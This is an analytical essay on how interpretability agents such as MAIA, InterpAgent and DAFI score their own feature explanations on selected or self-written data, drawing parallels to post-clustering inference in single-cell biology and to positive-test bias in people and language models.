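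For at least one feature, the improvement looks real. The baseline described it as "expressions related to knowledge and understanding", particularly about technology and troubleshooting. All four refined versions added that the text was in informal French, which the passages with the highest activations confirm. The refined versions were also very similar to each other, so the 80% figure is too demanding here. For another feature, the baseline outranked all the refined explanations.

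GPT-4o mini's results are also hard to interpret. Its baseline won almost twice as often as equal chances would predict, but we can't tell from the win rates whether its refinements were worse than the baseline or so similar that they amounted to fewer than four separate attempts.

A fairer comparison would test the top-ranked refined explanation against the baseline on new inputs that influenced neither of them. If the two were equally good, each would win half the time. About 300 features would be enough, because the standard error of the win rate would then be about 3 percentage points, and a true rate of 60% would be clearly distinguishable from 50%. The test also wouldn't cost much, since the whole refinement loop costs about $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini.

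A win rate above 50% would show that the chosen explanation was better, but perhaps only because the system had four more guesses to choose from. To test whether revising helps, researchers could also let the one-shot explainer make five attempts, choose the one that scores best on the old inputs, and use it in the comparison.

### What the paper tested on new inputs

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report no comparison of this kind. The closest is an appendix experiment on neurons in a small transformer trained on Python code. For each of 14 neurons, a language model wrote an explanation and then new prompts that should or should not activate the neuron. The explanations' mean accuracy was 75%, and 12 of the 14 did better than guessing. This is some evidence that the explanations predict responses to new inputs. But the model based the prompts on the explanations, and the experiment did not test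 one-shot explanations in the same way.

It is also unclear which inputs some of the seven metrics were computed on. The main text describes the positive examples as prompts that the agent writes to fit each explanation, but the appendix defines them as prompts on which the feature fires above a threshold. If the system used the appendix's definition, its t-test was circular, because it sorted prompts by activation and then tested whether their activations differed. The test would also give every explanation the same p-value on the same prompts, because the sorting doesn't depend on the explanation.

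The published results suggest that the t-test and Cohen's d used the labels that each explanation predicted, rather than labels set by the activation threshold. If so, they do test the explanation's predictions. For the French feature, the p-values range from below 0.001 to 1.00. One refined explanation has a Cohen's d of −0.72, so the feature was less active on the positive examples than on the controls. That would be impossible if the positive examples were the ones above the threshold.

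The explanation with a Cohen's d of −0.72 also got a perfect detection score. If the detection test used predicted labels too, a perfect score shows only that a language model could recognise which prompts fitted the explanation, whether or not they activated the feature. If it used labels based on activation, the detection test and the t-test must have used different examples. Publishing the examples and labels behind each score would show which of these happened.

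At least one metric reuses selection data. For this metric, a language model rates each explanation by how well it describes up to ten of the passages with the highest activations, and the baseline's author read passages of this kind. The overlap may be wider, because under its published instructions the agent should fetch examples for its rankings from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their activations, which is also the preferred source for its first hypothesis.

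Small samples make this worse, and the detection test uses only five examples of each kind. If five explanations each had a true balanced accuracy of 0.70 and independent errors, the best score among them on a test of that size would average about 0.87. This is only a rough guide to how large the inflation could be, because InterpAgent's detection metric is an F1 score rather than balanced accuracy. Writing separate prompts for each explanation also tends to make the errors more independent, which increases the inflation.

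### Choosing a feature from thousands

An agent that looks for a feature to explain has many more candidates than one that chooses among explanations. Suppose it searches 10,000 useless features, each of which fires at random on half of all inputs. It tests them on 12 texts about dogs and 12 about other things, and keeps the feature that separates the two groups best. If the features are independent, we would expect the best one to classify about 21 of the 24 texts correctly, a measured accuracy of about 0.87, although its true accuracy is 0.5.

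Choosing units and explanations and then evaluating them on the same data is the same mistake as choosing a region of interest from a brain scan and then measuring its response in that scan. Testing on new texts would quickly reveal it. The problem is harder to fix when the agent also uses the activations to group the texts.

InterpAgent searches for features with a component called FeatureFinder. It runs a set of prompts through the subject model and records every feature's activation on every prompt. It then compresses this table to at most 200 dimensions and links each prompt to the 15 others with the most similar activations. The Leiden algorithm divides the resulting network into clusters of closely linked prompts. Finally, FeatureFinder tests every feature for differences between groups of prompts. It keeps features with an adjusted p-value below 0.001, a Cohen's d above 0.3 and sufficiently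 high values on two other measures.

The seriousness of the problem depends on what "groups" means, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe in two ways. In their main text, the system compares prompts by labels supplied in advance, such as "Spanish", and they list the need for labels as a limitation. In their appendix, FeatureFinder looks for distinctive features in each cluster. If the system used the supplied labels, the p-values can be valid, because nobody looked at the activations to decide which prompts were Spanish. The highest effect sizes would still be inflated, as in the example with 10,000 features. If the system used the clusters, the p-values are circular too.

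If a single feature's activations are normally distributed noise, and the prompts are split at the average activation into high and low clusters, the clusters' averages will be about 1.6 standard deviations apart. Because each half varies less than the whole, Cohen's d will be about 2.6, and with 100 prompts a t-test would strongly reject the hypothesis that the clusters have equal averages. Neither a strict p-value threshold nor a minimum effect size of 0.3 would prevent this.

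Clustering on thousands of features forces a smaller difference between clusters on each feature, unless many of the features rise and fall together. This example therefore doesn't show how large FeatureFinder's bias is. But FeatureFinder's clusters didn't always match known categories. In one test with 17 languages and 200 prompts in each, the default settings produced 271 clusters. Their agreement with the true languages was only 0.024, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. With 20 languages and 500 prompts in each, agreement rose to 0.315, compared with 0.118 and 0.130 for two standard methods.

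Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used a language model to filter the statistical test's candidates for relevance and specificity. This left 18 of 2,453 candidates for the Romance languages and 6 of 3,394 for the Semitic languages. They then showed that the remaining features were significantly more active on prompts from the right category than on random controls. For the languages they used 500 prompts each, the same number as FeatureFinder's default, but they don't state whether these were new prompts. If FeatureFinder had already searched them, the final check repeated the selection.

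### The same problem in single-cell biology

Biologists have struggled with this problem for years. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in thousands of individual cells. Researchers group the cells into clusters, treat the clusters as cell types, and then test which genes differ between them. FeatureFinder's analysis is very similar, with prompts in place of cells and features in place of genes.

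In *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) simulated 500 cells with five genes and drew every count from the same distribution, so there was only one type of cell. They asked a clustering algorithm for two clusters and tested each gene for a difference between them. All five p-values were small. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) explains that clustering itself forces the groups apart, so a significant difference may result only from the clustering.

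The practice is nevertheless common. Seurat, one of the most popular programs for this analysis, has a tutorial that clusters the cells and then tests for differences on the same data.

Forming clusters with half of the cells and testing for differences in the other half can still produce far too many false positives. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) found this in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* by simulating data with no real groups. They clustered a training half, assigned each observation in the test half to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and ran a standard test on the test half.

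Comparing the clusters on the second half of the data is still circular, because the new observations don't come with cluster labels. To assign them, the researchers have to look at the measurements they are about to test. If a new prompt has a high activation by chance, it is more likely to join the cluster with high activations, so the difference between the clusters reappears.

Researchers can instead split the genes, forming clusters with one half and testing the other. Neufeld and colleagues found that this gives valid p-values in their setting, where the genes are independent when there are no real groups. But to test every gene, researchers have to swap the halves, so each half is tested against a different set of clusters. Splitting sparse-autoencoder features this way has a further problem. Features that respond to related things are often active together, so noise in a feature used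 for clustering could affect the features held back for testing.

### Tests that allow for the clustering

One group of remedies, called selective inference, uses all the data for both steps and changes the test to allow for the selection. A standard test calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The selective version restricts this to datasets that would have produced the same clusters:

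p = P(difference ≥ observed difference | the algorithm returns these clusters)

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with two clusters whose centres are 4 apart. They moved the clusters closer together and further apart, and found that the algorithm would identify the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. A distance below 2.8 was therefore never a possible result for this pair. The test should measure how often chance would give a distance of at least 4 among only the cases where it gives at least 2.8, which is much more often than among all cases.

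The calculation requires a model of the noise and a precise account of how the clustering algorithm behaves. Gao and colleagues worked it out for hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. Chen and Gao's *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the approach to differences in one feature at a time, the kind FeatureFinder tests for. These tests assume normally distributed noise with a known variance, but researchers usually have to estimate the variance. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between controlling false positives and detecting real differences.

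The closest match to FeatureFinder is the method in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026), which handles clusters that an algorithm finds in a neural network's internal representations. But it tests for differences in the network's inputs, which must be numbers with normally distributed noise, and the theory requires a piecewise-linear network. FeatureFinder tests the internal features themselves, and its inputs are sentences. It also clusters prompts with a graph-based algorithm, and Neufeld and colleagues, in their 2026 review, knew of no practical selective test for such clusters.

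### Splitting every measurement in two

The other group of remedies divides each measurement instead of the cells. In count splitting, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2022, researchers toss a coin for each molecule counted in a cell to decide which of two datasets it goes in. Every cell then appears in both datasets, so researchers can cluster the cells using only the first and apply the same labels to the second. If the original counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random counts, the two datasets are independent.

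Data thinning extends the idea to other distributions. For a normally distributed measurement Y with variance σ², it draws extra noise ζ with variance ε(1 − ε)σ² and calculates

Y_select = εY + ζ
Y_test = Y − Y_select

where ε is the share of the information that goes into the selection. The two parts are independent, but only if σ² is correct.

Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024) show why this is a serious obstacle in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*. The correct variance is the one within each true cluster, but researchers don't know the true clusters before clustering. If they use the variance of the whole dataset instead, it also includes the differences between clusters. The two parts then have a covariance within each true cluster equal to that cluster's own variance minus the overall variance, so they are no longer independent and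 false positives return.

Neufeld and colleagues compared the remedies on real blood cells of known types. One dataset contained 1,000 cells of a single type, so an accurate test should have found few differences. The standard method performed worst. Thinning was better but still produced too many small p-values, probably because the data didn't fit its assumptions. Selective inference did reasonably well, but did much worse when they built the dataset slightly differently.

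Another dataset contained two types of cell that really differed. The standard method found 800 of 1,000 genes with p < 0.01, while the corrected methods found between 644 and 714. All of them separated the two types almost perfectly. When groups are very different, double dipping may not change the overall conclusion much, so features that distinguish Japanese from French are probably safe. Double dipping is more concerning when an agent finds an unexpected cluster among similar prompts and reports features that set it apart.

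Thinning works on RNA counts because each count is a random sample of the molecules in a cell and can be divided into two smaller samples. It doesn't transfer directly to language models, because a feature's activation on a sentence is an exact number with no random part to divide. Researchers could instead write two paraphrases of every prompt, form clusters with one version and test for differences between them on the other. This would show whether a difference persists after rewording, but only for those prompts, and the two versions could share accidental details such as an unusual name.

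Prompts have an advantage over cells because people can read them. If an agent finds a cluster that seems to be Spanish prompts, it can define the group as "prompts in Spanish." A language detector, or a person who hasn't seen the activations, can then sort new prompts by that definition. The new groups don't depend on the activations, so an ordinary test on the new prompts is valid. If nobody can describe a cluster well enough to sort new prompts, it probably shouldn't be used yet as evidence for what a feature means.

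### Selecting on one half and testing on the other

Some interpretability researchers have already separated selection from testing. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that help language models choose true answers over false ones. It did not use an agent, but it also had to choose a few units from a very large number. It cites Kriegeskorte's and Vul's papers on circular analysis as the reason for its design.

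The researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that tempt people and models into common misconceptions. Each question had one true and one false answer. For each neuron, they estimated how much more it raised the probability of the true answer than of the false one. They used half of the questions to select neurons with large and consistent effects. On the other half, they tested whether the average of this difference for those neurons was above zero, and corrected for the number of tests.

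Splitting the data works here because the answer key sorts the answers into true and false groups, so classifying answers in the second half doesn't require looking at neuron activations.

Li and colleagues then set the selected neurons to zero and measured the effect on the models' answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off 37 selected neurons reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA from 62.2% to 43.3%, while switching off 37 random neurons left it at 62.1%. Accuracy fell in all six models they tested, although in one it fell by less than 1.5 points with 655 neurons switched off.

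This later step was less well protected against circularity than the t-tests. One of the thresholds for selecting neurons had to differ between models, so Li and colleagues set it by trial and error. They started at 20% and adjusted it until switching off the neurons noticeably changed performance without stopping the model from following instructions. The final values ranged from 1% to 25%. If they measured performance on TruthfulQA, they chose the neurons partly because switching them off lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA. The random neurons used for comparison were not selected this way. A fairer control would try several random sets for each model and keep the one that changed performance most.

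The p-values for the fall in accuracy also account for only part of the noise. They come from ten repetitions in which the researchers changed the order of the two answers but kept the same questions. The repetitions show that the effect doesn't depend on answer order, but they give little evidence of how much the result would vary with different questions.

The best evidence comes from two other question sets, TriviaQA and MMLU, which the researchers did not use to identify the neurons. With the neurons switched off, accuracy fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 70.2% to 62.4% on TriviaQA and from 61.3% to 53.9% on MMLU. Several of the other falls were under one point, and the table has no random-neuron control for these datasets, so some of the loss could reflect general damage to the models. The effect on Llama-3.1-8B was 19 points on TruthfulQA, more than twice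 the effect on either of the other sets. Differences between the questions may explain part of this gap, and tuning the threshold may have inflated the TruthfulQA result. Testing the same neurons on new questions in the style of TruthfulQA would help to separate these explanations.

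## Tests that an agent writes from its own explanation

New inputs would settle many doubts about scores based on old data, but an interpreter agent usually writes the new inputs itself. Nobody has run these inputs through the subject model before, but they still depend on the agent's explanation, because it determined which inputs the agent tried, as with the twelve sentences about dogs.

### Which mistakes a test can expose

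The psychologists Klayman and Ha (1987) studied this problem in people and worked out which tests can refute which wrong hypotheses. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) restate this analysis in *FALSIFYBENCH*, and it applies easily to units in a network. Let R be the set of inputs that activate the unit, and H the set that should activate it if the explanation is right. A positive test uses an input from H, and a negative test uses an input from outside H. A test refutes the explanation only if an input in H leaves the unit inactive or an input outside H activates it.

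The overlap between H and R determines which of these can happen. The table shows the possibilities for a unit that responds to all animals.

| Explanation | Relation of H to R | Tests that can expose the mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | H is too narrow | Negative only | A cat activates the unit |
| "living things" | H is too broad | Positive only | An oak tree leaves it inactive |
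| "things on a farm" | H and R partly overlap | Either | A tractor leaves it inactive, or a whale activates it |
| "vehicles" | H and R share nothing | Either | A bus leaves it inactive, or a cat activates it |
| "animals" | H equals R | None | There is no mistake to find |

Positive tests are useful, and running them isn't necessarily irrational. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two examples. The website Neuronpedia had labelled one feature as web development instructions and another as third-person singular verbs. Texts generated from these labels failed to activate the features, which is good evidence that both labels were wrong.

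The replacement label for the second feature was the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts generated from that label activated the feature more strongly than anything Neuronpedia had recorded for it, and the paper treats this as definitive confirmation. But the texts only show that "Hates" in a film title is enough to activate the feature, not whether the film title is necessary or whether "Loves" would work just as well. A newspaper headline with "Hates" and a film title with "Loves" would test this, but a procedure that writes texts to fit the label won't produce either.

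An agent that relies on positive tests therefore tends to drift toward narrower explanations. It narrows the explanation when a test fails, as SAGE did when it went from contractions with "n't" to "can't", and stops when every test passes. But any explanation that lies entirely inside R will pass, even if it covers very little of R. If R contains all animals, then "animals", "dogs" and "spaniels" would all pass. MAIA's instructions also encourage narrowing by asking for a very specific description, such as "dogs running on the grass" instead of just "dog". They ask for a complete description too, but positive tests can't show whether a description is complete.

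The same point has a standard translation into two measures:

precision = the share of inputs in H that activate the unit
recall = the share of activating inputs that are in H

Positive tests estimate precision. To estimate recall, someone has to find inputs that activate the unit without using the explanation to look for them.

In a sample of 10,000 passages of ordinary text, 100 might activate the animal unit. If only 20 passages in the sample mention a dog, and all 20 activate the unit, the explanation "dogs" has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2. Negative tests chosen at random from the 9,980 passages without a dog would rarely reveal the low recall, because only 80 of those passages activate the unit. Twelve such tests would include a counterexample about 9% of the time, and it would take more than 370 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Drawing from the 100 activating passages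 is much more efficient, because 80 of them are counterexamples.

Even the precision estimate applies only to the sort of text the agent writes. If we ask a language model for sentences about dogs, we will probably get sentences about pets and walks in the park. We are less likely to get sentences about hot dogs or dog-eared books, so the test won't show whether the unit responds to the animal or the word.

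### How language models choose their tests

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People tended to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two, and then try triples like 8, 10, 12, which fit both the guess and the real rule. Only six participants got the rule right on their first attempt, though 21 found it eventually.

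Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this experiment on language models in *Failing to Falsify*. They wrote sets of four rules and started each game with a triple that fitted all four, any of which could be the hidden rule. The model then alternated between guessing the rule and testing a new triple, for up to 45 turns. The study used 80 games and 11 set-ups, because three of the eight models played both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning first.

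Most tests were positive. About one in eight of the tests run by Qwen3-32B with thinking were negative, and it found the rule in 41% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer, used negative tests about two times in five and found the rule in 73% of games.

The researchers then tried two prompts that psychologists developed for people. In the first, the model is told to choose a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. In the second, it is told to find two rules, the hidden rule and a rule that covers every triple that breaks the hidden one, so a triple outside the first rule is a positive test of the second. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

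Those figures are the average for the six set-ups with thinking. Across all 11 set-ups, the published average rose less, from 32% to 39%, and in those without thinking the two-rule prompt lowered it. Finding rules also depends on more than choosing better tests. All three Qwen3 models found more rules with thinking switched on, even though they ran a smaller share of negative tests.

Another task is closer to an interpreter agent's job. The model places objects on a machine to work out which ones switch it on and how they combine, for example whether one is enough or all are needed. With the prompt about opposites, Qwen3-32B with thinking solved 86% of these puzzles, up from 57%. Two other models gained only two points.

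*FALSIFYBENCH* uses words instead of numbers, and its games closely resemble the dog example. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. If the hidden category is animals, the three starting items might all be vertebrates, such as a skimmer (a type of bird), or all be dogs. On each turn the player states its hypothesis and proposes three more items. The game ends when the player guesses the category or after 20 turns. Because the starting items come from a narrower category than the hidden one, the first hypothesis is usually too narrow, and only negative tests can correct it.

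The researchers ran 100 of these games with each of 12 models. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of its games, and 27% of its tests were positive. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%. Among models without extended reasoning, between 66% and 82% of tests were positive. Across all 12 models, those with a larger share of positive tests tended to solve fewer games (rank correlation −0.779).

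A correlation across 12 models can't show that negative testing caused the success, since better models differ in many ways. But an analysis of individual games that controlled for differences between the models still found far fewer wins in games with many positive tests. Models also failed because they thought of the wrong hypotheses. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed a rule about spelling at some point, such as all the items starting with the same letter. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its wrong hypotheses more often than GPT-5.2-Chat did, but won fewer games.

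Both experiments mostly used hidden rules that were broader than the obvious guess, which is the worst case for positive testing, and we can't infer from them how often an interpreter agent is in that position. The models tested are also behind the best ones of late 2026, which may choose tests better. In other ways the games were easier than explaining a unit. Jhaveri and colleagues counted a game as solved if any guess along the way was right. The players in *FALSIFYBENCH* were told when a guess was wrong and could try again, but an interpreter agent gets no such feedback on its label.

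A better agent would write fewer narrow explanations, but the grade wouldn't be any more trustworthy if the agent still wrote the test from its own explanation.

### MAIA's 42 prompts

Rott Shaham and colleagues graded MAIA on images that it hadn't seen. They sampled 100 units from each of three vision networks and compared MAIA's descriptions with those of MILAN, an earlier system that labels a fixed set of images. For a quarter of the units, they also had descriptions from human experts who ran experiments with MAIA's tools.

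A new instance of GPT-4 read each description and wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for images that should have no particular effect on it. For "intricate masks", the first group included "A Venetian mask" and the second "A red bus". Three descriptions gave 42 prompts. From these, another instance of GPT-4 picked the seven that fitted each description's label best and the seven that fitted it worst. The researchers generated the images and measured the unit's activations. If a label is good, the unit should activate strongly on the seven best-fitting images and weakly on the seven worst-fitting ones.

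Much of this test is held out. The images are new, neither instance of GPT-4 receives the results of MAIA's experiments, and each label is also tested on prompts inspired by competing labels. But the subjects of the images are not held out, because all 42 prompts come from the descriptions that the test is meant to grade. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test mainly distinguishes between labelling methods, and is informative only if those methods produce relevant prompts.

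If all three descriptions of the animal unit said "dogs", probably no prompt would show a cat, and all three would get excellent scores. MAIA and MILAN could easily miss the same thing, because MAIA often starts with the photographs that activate a unit most, and MILAN also labels images of this kind.

Competition between descriptions doesn't fully solve the problem, even when one of them is right. Suppose MAIA labels a unit "dogs", while the other two labels are both "animals", which is correct, and lead to 14 prompts about animals other than dogs. "Dogs" gets matched with its own seven dog prompts, which all activate the unit, and probably with seven neutral prompts, such as the red bus, which don't. The 14 prompts about other animals would have exposed the mistake, but they are neither the best nor the worst fit for "dogs", so they don't count, and "dogs" could score as well as "animals".

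A simple fix for this part would be to have the scorer classify all 42 prompts. "Dogs" would then correctly predict 7 of the 21 animal images and all 21 neutral ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67, while "animals" would get 1.0.

MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's on all three networks and often did as well as the experts'. The comparison with MILAN is fairly convincing because both were tested on the same prompts. The activations are weaker evidence of how complete MAIA's descriptions are.

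### A fresh copy of the model

If MAIA's hypothesis involves dogs, MAIA may describe a blurry shape as a dog. The fresh instance of GPT-4V that it can consult during its experiments is a partial safeguard, because an instance that hasn't seen the hypothesis is less likely to do so.

This reduces bias in how the results are interpreted, but not in which experiments are chosen. If MAIA generates ten images of dogs and they all activate the unit, even an unbiased observer will report ten dogs. Both instances are also the same model, so they are likely to make the same visual mistakes.

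MAIA also decides when to use the tool. Rott Shaham and colleagues saw it do so when earlier hypotheses had failed or the images were complicated. When an explanation is too narrow but keeps passing its tests, MAIA has neither of these reasons to use the tool. The tool would be more useful if the fresh instance also proposed the next experiment, or if MAIA had to use the tool before finishing.

### Prompts just outside the explanation

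The most direct remedy is to make the agent test what its explanation leaves out. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent does this with matched controls. Liu and colleagues do it with boundary prompts in DAFI, their September 2026 agent for explaining a feature's inputs and outputs. A language model reads the current explanation and writes positive prompts, which should activate the feature, and boundary prompts, which are close in meaning but shouldn't. The agent then calculates

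Act = the share of positive prompts with an activation above τ
Bnd = the share of boundary prompts with an activation of τ or below
Input score = 2 × Act × Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

where τ is a threshold that the system sets for each explanation. The last formula is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. If the boundary prompts for "dogs" were about cats and horses, the animal unit would respond to all of them. Bnd would be 0, and so would the score.

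Boundary prompts provide some of the best evidence that agents' explanations are too narrow. Liu and colleagues scored SAGE's explanations of 100 features in this way. About 15% of the positive prompts failed to activate the feature, and about 27% of the boundary prompts activated it even though the explanations implied they wouldn't. So SAGE's explanations were too narrow more often than they were too broad, at least among the prompts the language model wrote. Some of the boundary prompts may have accidentally contained a trigger, which would make the 27% too high.

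DAFI's explanations failed less often, at rates of about 8% and 9%. But DAFI revises its explanations to improve this score and then keeps the best round, while SAGE accepts explanations based on positive tests. Most of DAFI's lead came from the boundary prompts, which SAGE's explanations had not been optimized to satisfy.

The weakness of the method is that the agent chooses which neighbouring prompts to test. Suppose a unit responds to animals in general, but the agent's explanation is "dogs". Prompts about cats could reveal the error, but the agent might instead choose prompts about hot dogs and dog-eared books. The unit would probably stay inactive on those, and "dogs" would get a perfect score.

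An explanation of one of DAFI's features scored 1.0 on both the positive and the boundary prompts, although it mentioned only the Italian words "Nei", "Nella" and "Nel", which mean "in the". When the agent tried every token in the subject model's vocabulary, the feature responded most strongly to "InThe", at 40.25, and "inthe", at 29.00. The Italian words came lower, between 15 and 22, and related French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew words also activated the feature. The boundary prompts evidently didn't include the two strongest triggers or anything else that would have shown that the explanation was incomplete.

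The tests may also have used very few prompts. The average scores for each group of 50 features are all multiples of 1/250, which suggests five prompts of each kind per feature. The pass mark is 0.8, or four out of five. If a third of the neighbouring inputs that a writer might choose activate the feature, an explanation would still pass the boundary test 46% of the time.

DAFI's response to a failed boundary test is also odd. If an input outside the explanation activates the feature, the explanation is too narrow and the agent should widen it. But the paper's table of repairs attributes this failure to an explanation that is too broad, and the suggested fixes are to add explicit exclusions and write harder boundary prompts. The repair for failed positive prompts is also to narrow the explanation. An agent that followed the table literally would narrow its explanation after either kind of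 failure, and could raise its score by doing so, since it writes new prompts each time. DAFI can see the activations and may often make the right change anyway, but it would be worth checking whether its explanations get narrower from round to round while their scores go up.

A second language model could write new test prompts to check how much the Input score depends on which model writes them. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol re-evaluate their other two scores, which measure the output explanation and its link to the input, but they don't report having it write new positive and boundary prompts. This would take little extra work, and a large fall in the Input score would show that the original prompts had been too easy.

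### Counterexamples and rival explanations

Researchers can also find neighbouring inputs in existing text instead of writing them. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use similarity to find close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. They found that testing on these sentences refutes explanations more effectively and exposes biases in existing methods. They also developed a tree-based explainer that breaks an explanation into components and revises it step by step.

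An agent is less likely to steer this kind of test, because sentences are chosen for their similarity to real activating sentences, not by the wording of the explanation. Close negatives catch explanations that are too broad, a fault that Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi consider common in automatic explanations. But close negatives can't show that "dogs" is too narrow an explanation for the animal unit, because a sentence about a cat activates the unit and so isn't a negative. To catch explanations that are too narrow, the test also needs varied activating sentences.

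An agent can also choose what to test by considering rival explanations. If it has to consider "animals" alongside "dogs", a sentence about a cat is a negative test of "dogs" and a positive test of "animals", so an agent with a habit of positive testing will run it. The two-rule prompt in Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment works in much the same way. The result is also informative, because if the unit has a 95% chance of responding to the cat sentence under "animals" and a 5% chance under "dogs", a response favours "animals" by 19 to 1.

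Han and colleagues designed SAGE to keep several explanations at once, partly because one feature can respond to several unrelated patterns. Each explanation may therefore be correct about part of the feature's behavior. To test the explanations against each other, an agent has to look for an input for which they predict different responses.

The main limit is that the same agent usually thinks of all the rival explanations. An agent that lists "dogs", "pets" and "mammals" would test a cat and a whale and settle on "mammals", but it might never try a sparrow. "Mammals" is a much better explanation than "dogs" but still too narrow. Asking a different model for rivals, or one that has seen the activating passages but not the explanation, would make it less likely that every candidate has the same gap.

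### Inputs chosen without the explanation

None of these remedies can guarantee that the agent will think of the right counterexample. Measuring recall requires inputs chosen without looking at the explanation, and DAFI includes a good tool for this. It puts each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in the subject model's vocabulary straight after the marker that opens a text and records how strongly the feature responds. The agent used this tool to find "InThe", which didn't appear in any of the 45 example passages on Neuronpedia. For a single feature, the tool needs about an eighth of the computing required to scan Neuronpedia's text collection.

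A scan like this is exhaustive, but only for one very short context. Another feature didn't respond to any token on its own, but when DAFI put the word "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated it, led by "soundness" and "flawless". A feature that responds to sarcasm or to the last step of a proof would need far more context.

Passages of natural text provide longer contexts, but a scorer may sort them correctly without using the explanation. A separate model could write a varied set of inputs without seeing the explanation. Inputs from any source no longer provide an independent test if the agent uses the results to revise its explanation, as DAFI does with its vocabulary scan. The agent could repeat the scan with a different opening word for the final test.

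### What agent-written inputs can do

It would be a mistake to ban agents from writing their own inputs, because things that usually occur together in real text or photographs are often hard to tell apart without making new examples. MAIA, for instance, can add antelope horns to an image of a horse to test whether a unit responds to the horns or the animal.

The best example with language models is *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Researchers had been identifying "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text. But step-by-step reasoning contains many words such as "wait" and "but", so a feature that only detects those words would pass this test. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the team took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds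 of text, then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across the combinations, between 45% and 90% of the features responded.

For the features that didn't, a language model wrote targeted counterexamples, including both non-reasoning texts that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning passages that kept the meaning but no longer activated it. No feature met the team's criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

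This search was as directed as any agent's positive tests, but its results are easier to trust because a counterexample doesn't have to be a random sample. If a cat activates the unit, "only dogs" is wrong, however long the agent spent looking for that cat. But a directed search can't show how often the explanation fails in practice. Ma and colleagues describe their definition of a reasoning feature as intentionally strict, and a thorough search might find exceptions for features that track reasoning well most of the time. They also tried several ways of inserting words and classified each feature by the strongest effect, which inflates the share of word-driven features just as choosing the best of several explanations inflates its score.

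MAIA's experiments have also improved a network's accuracy on pictures that MAIA didn't choose. Rott Shaham and colleagues used a set of pictures of four dog breeds in which each breed usually appeared against one type of background. A classifier trained on such pictures can learn to recognise the background instead of the dog. MAIA ran experiments on 50 of the network's most informative neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of its surroundings. On test pictures with different pairings of breed and background, a classifier that used only those 22 was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 77.9% for all 50 neurons and 75.7% for 22 chosen by a standard statistical method. MAIA used its own experiments to choose the neurons, but the test pictures came from an existing dataset whose makers had never seen MAIA's explanations.

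## Test items that reveal the answer without the explanation

Taking test passages from ordinary text stops an agent from writing the test itself. But evaluation software usually uses the unit's activations to decide which passages to include, where to cut them and what to show the scorer, so even passages the explainer has never seen can give the scorer hints about the right answers.

### The corpus affects what a unit seems to mean

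Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that what a neuron appears to detect can depend on which texts researchers search. They ranked the sentences in four collections by how strongly each one activated a neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about what particular songs meant. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described a historical event. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

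An explainer that saw only the Quora sentences would probably write "questions about the meaning of songs". This label would probably score well on the next ten sentences in the Quora ranking, even though the explainer had never seen them. It would fail on text from Wikipedia.

Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from the top of a ranking or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. They also found one for 27 of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons with no expected meaning. So a clear pattern in the top sentences is weak evidence that a unit represents something. Across the four collections, the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

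Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences internally. Each collection occupies its own region, so the most extreme sentences in any direction differ between collections. Nearby sentences also tend to be about similar things, so the ten most extreme ones often share a topic. Some annotators were also much quicker than others to see patterns. The illusion wasn't total, because the frequency of some words rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every hypothesis on several datasets.

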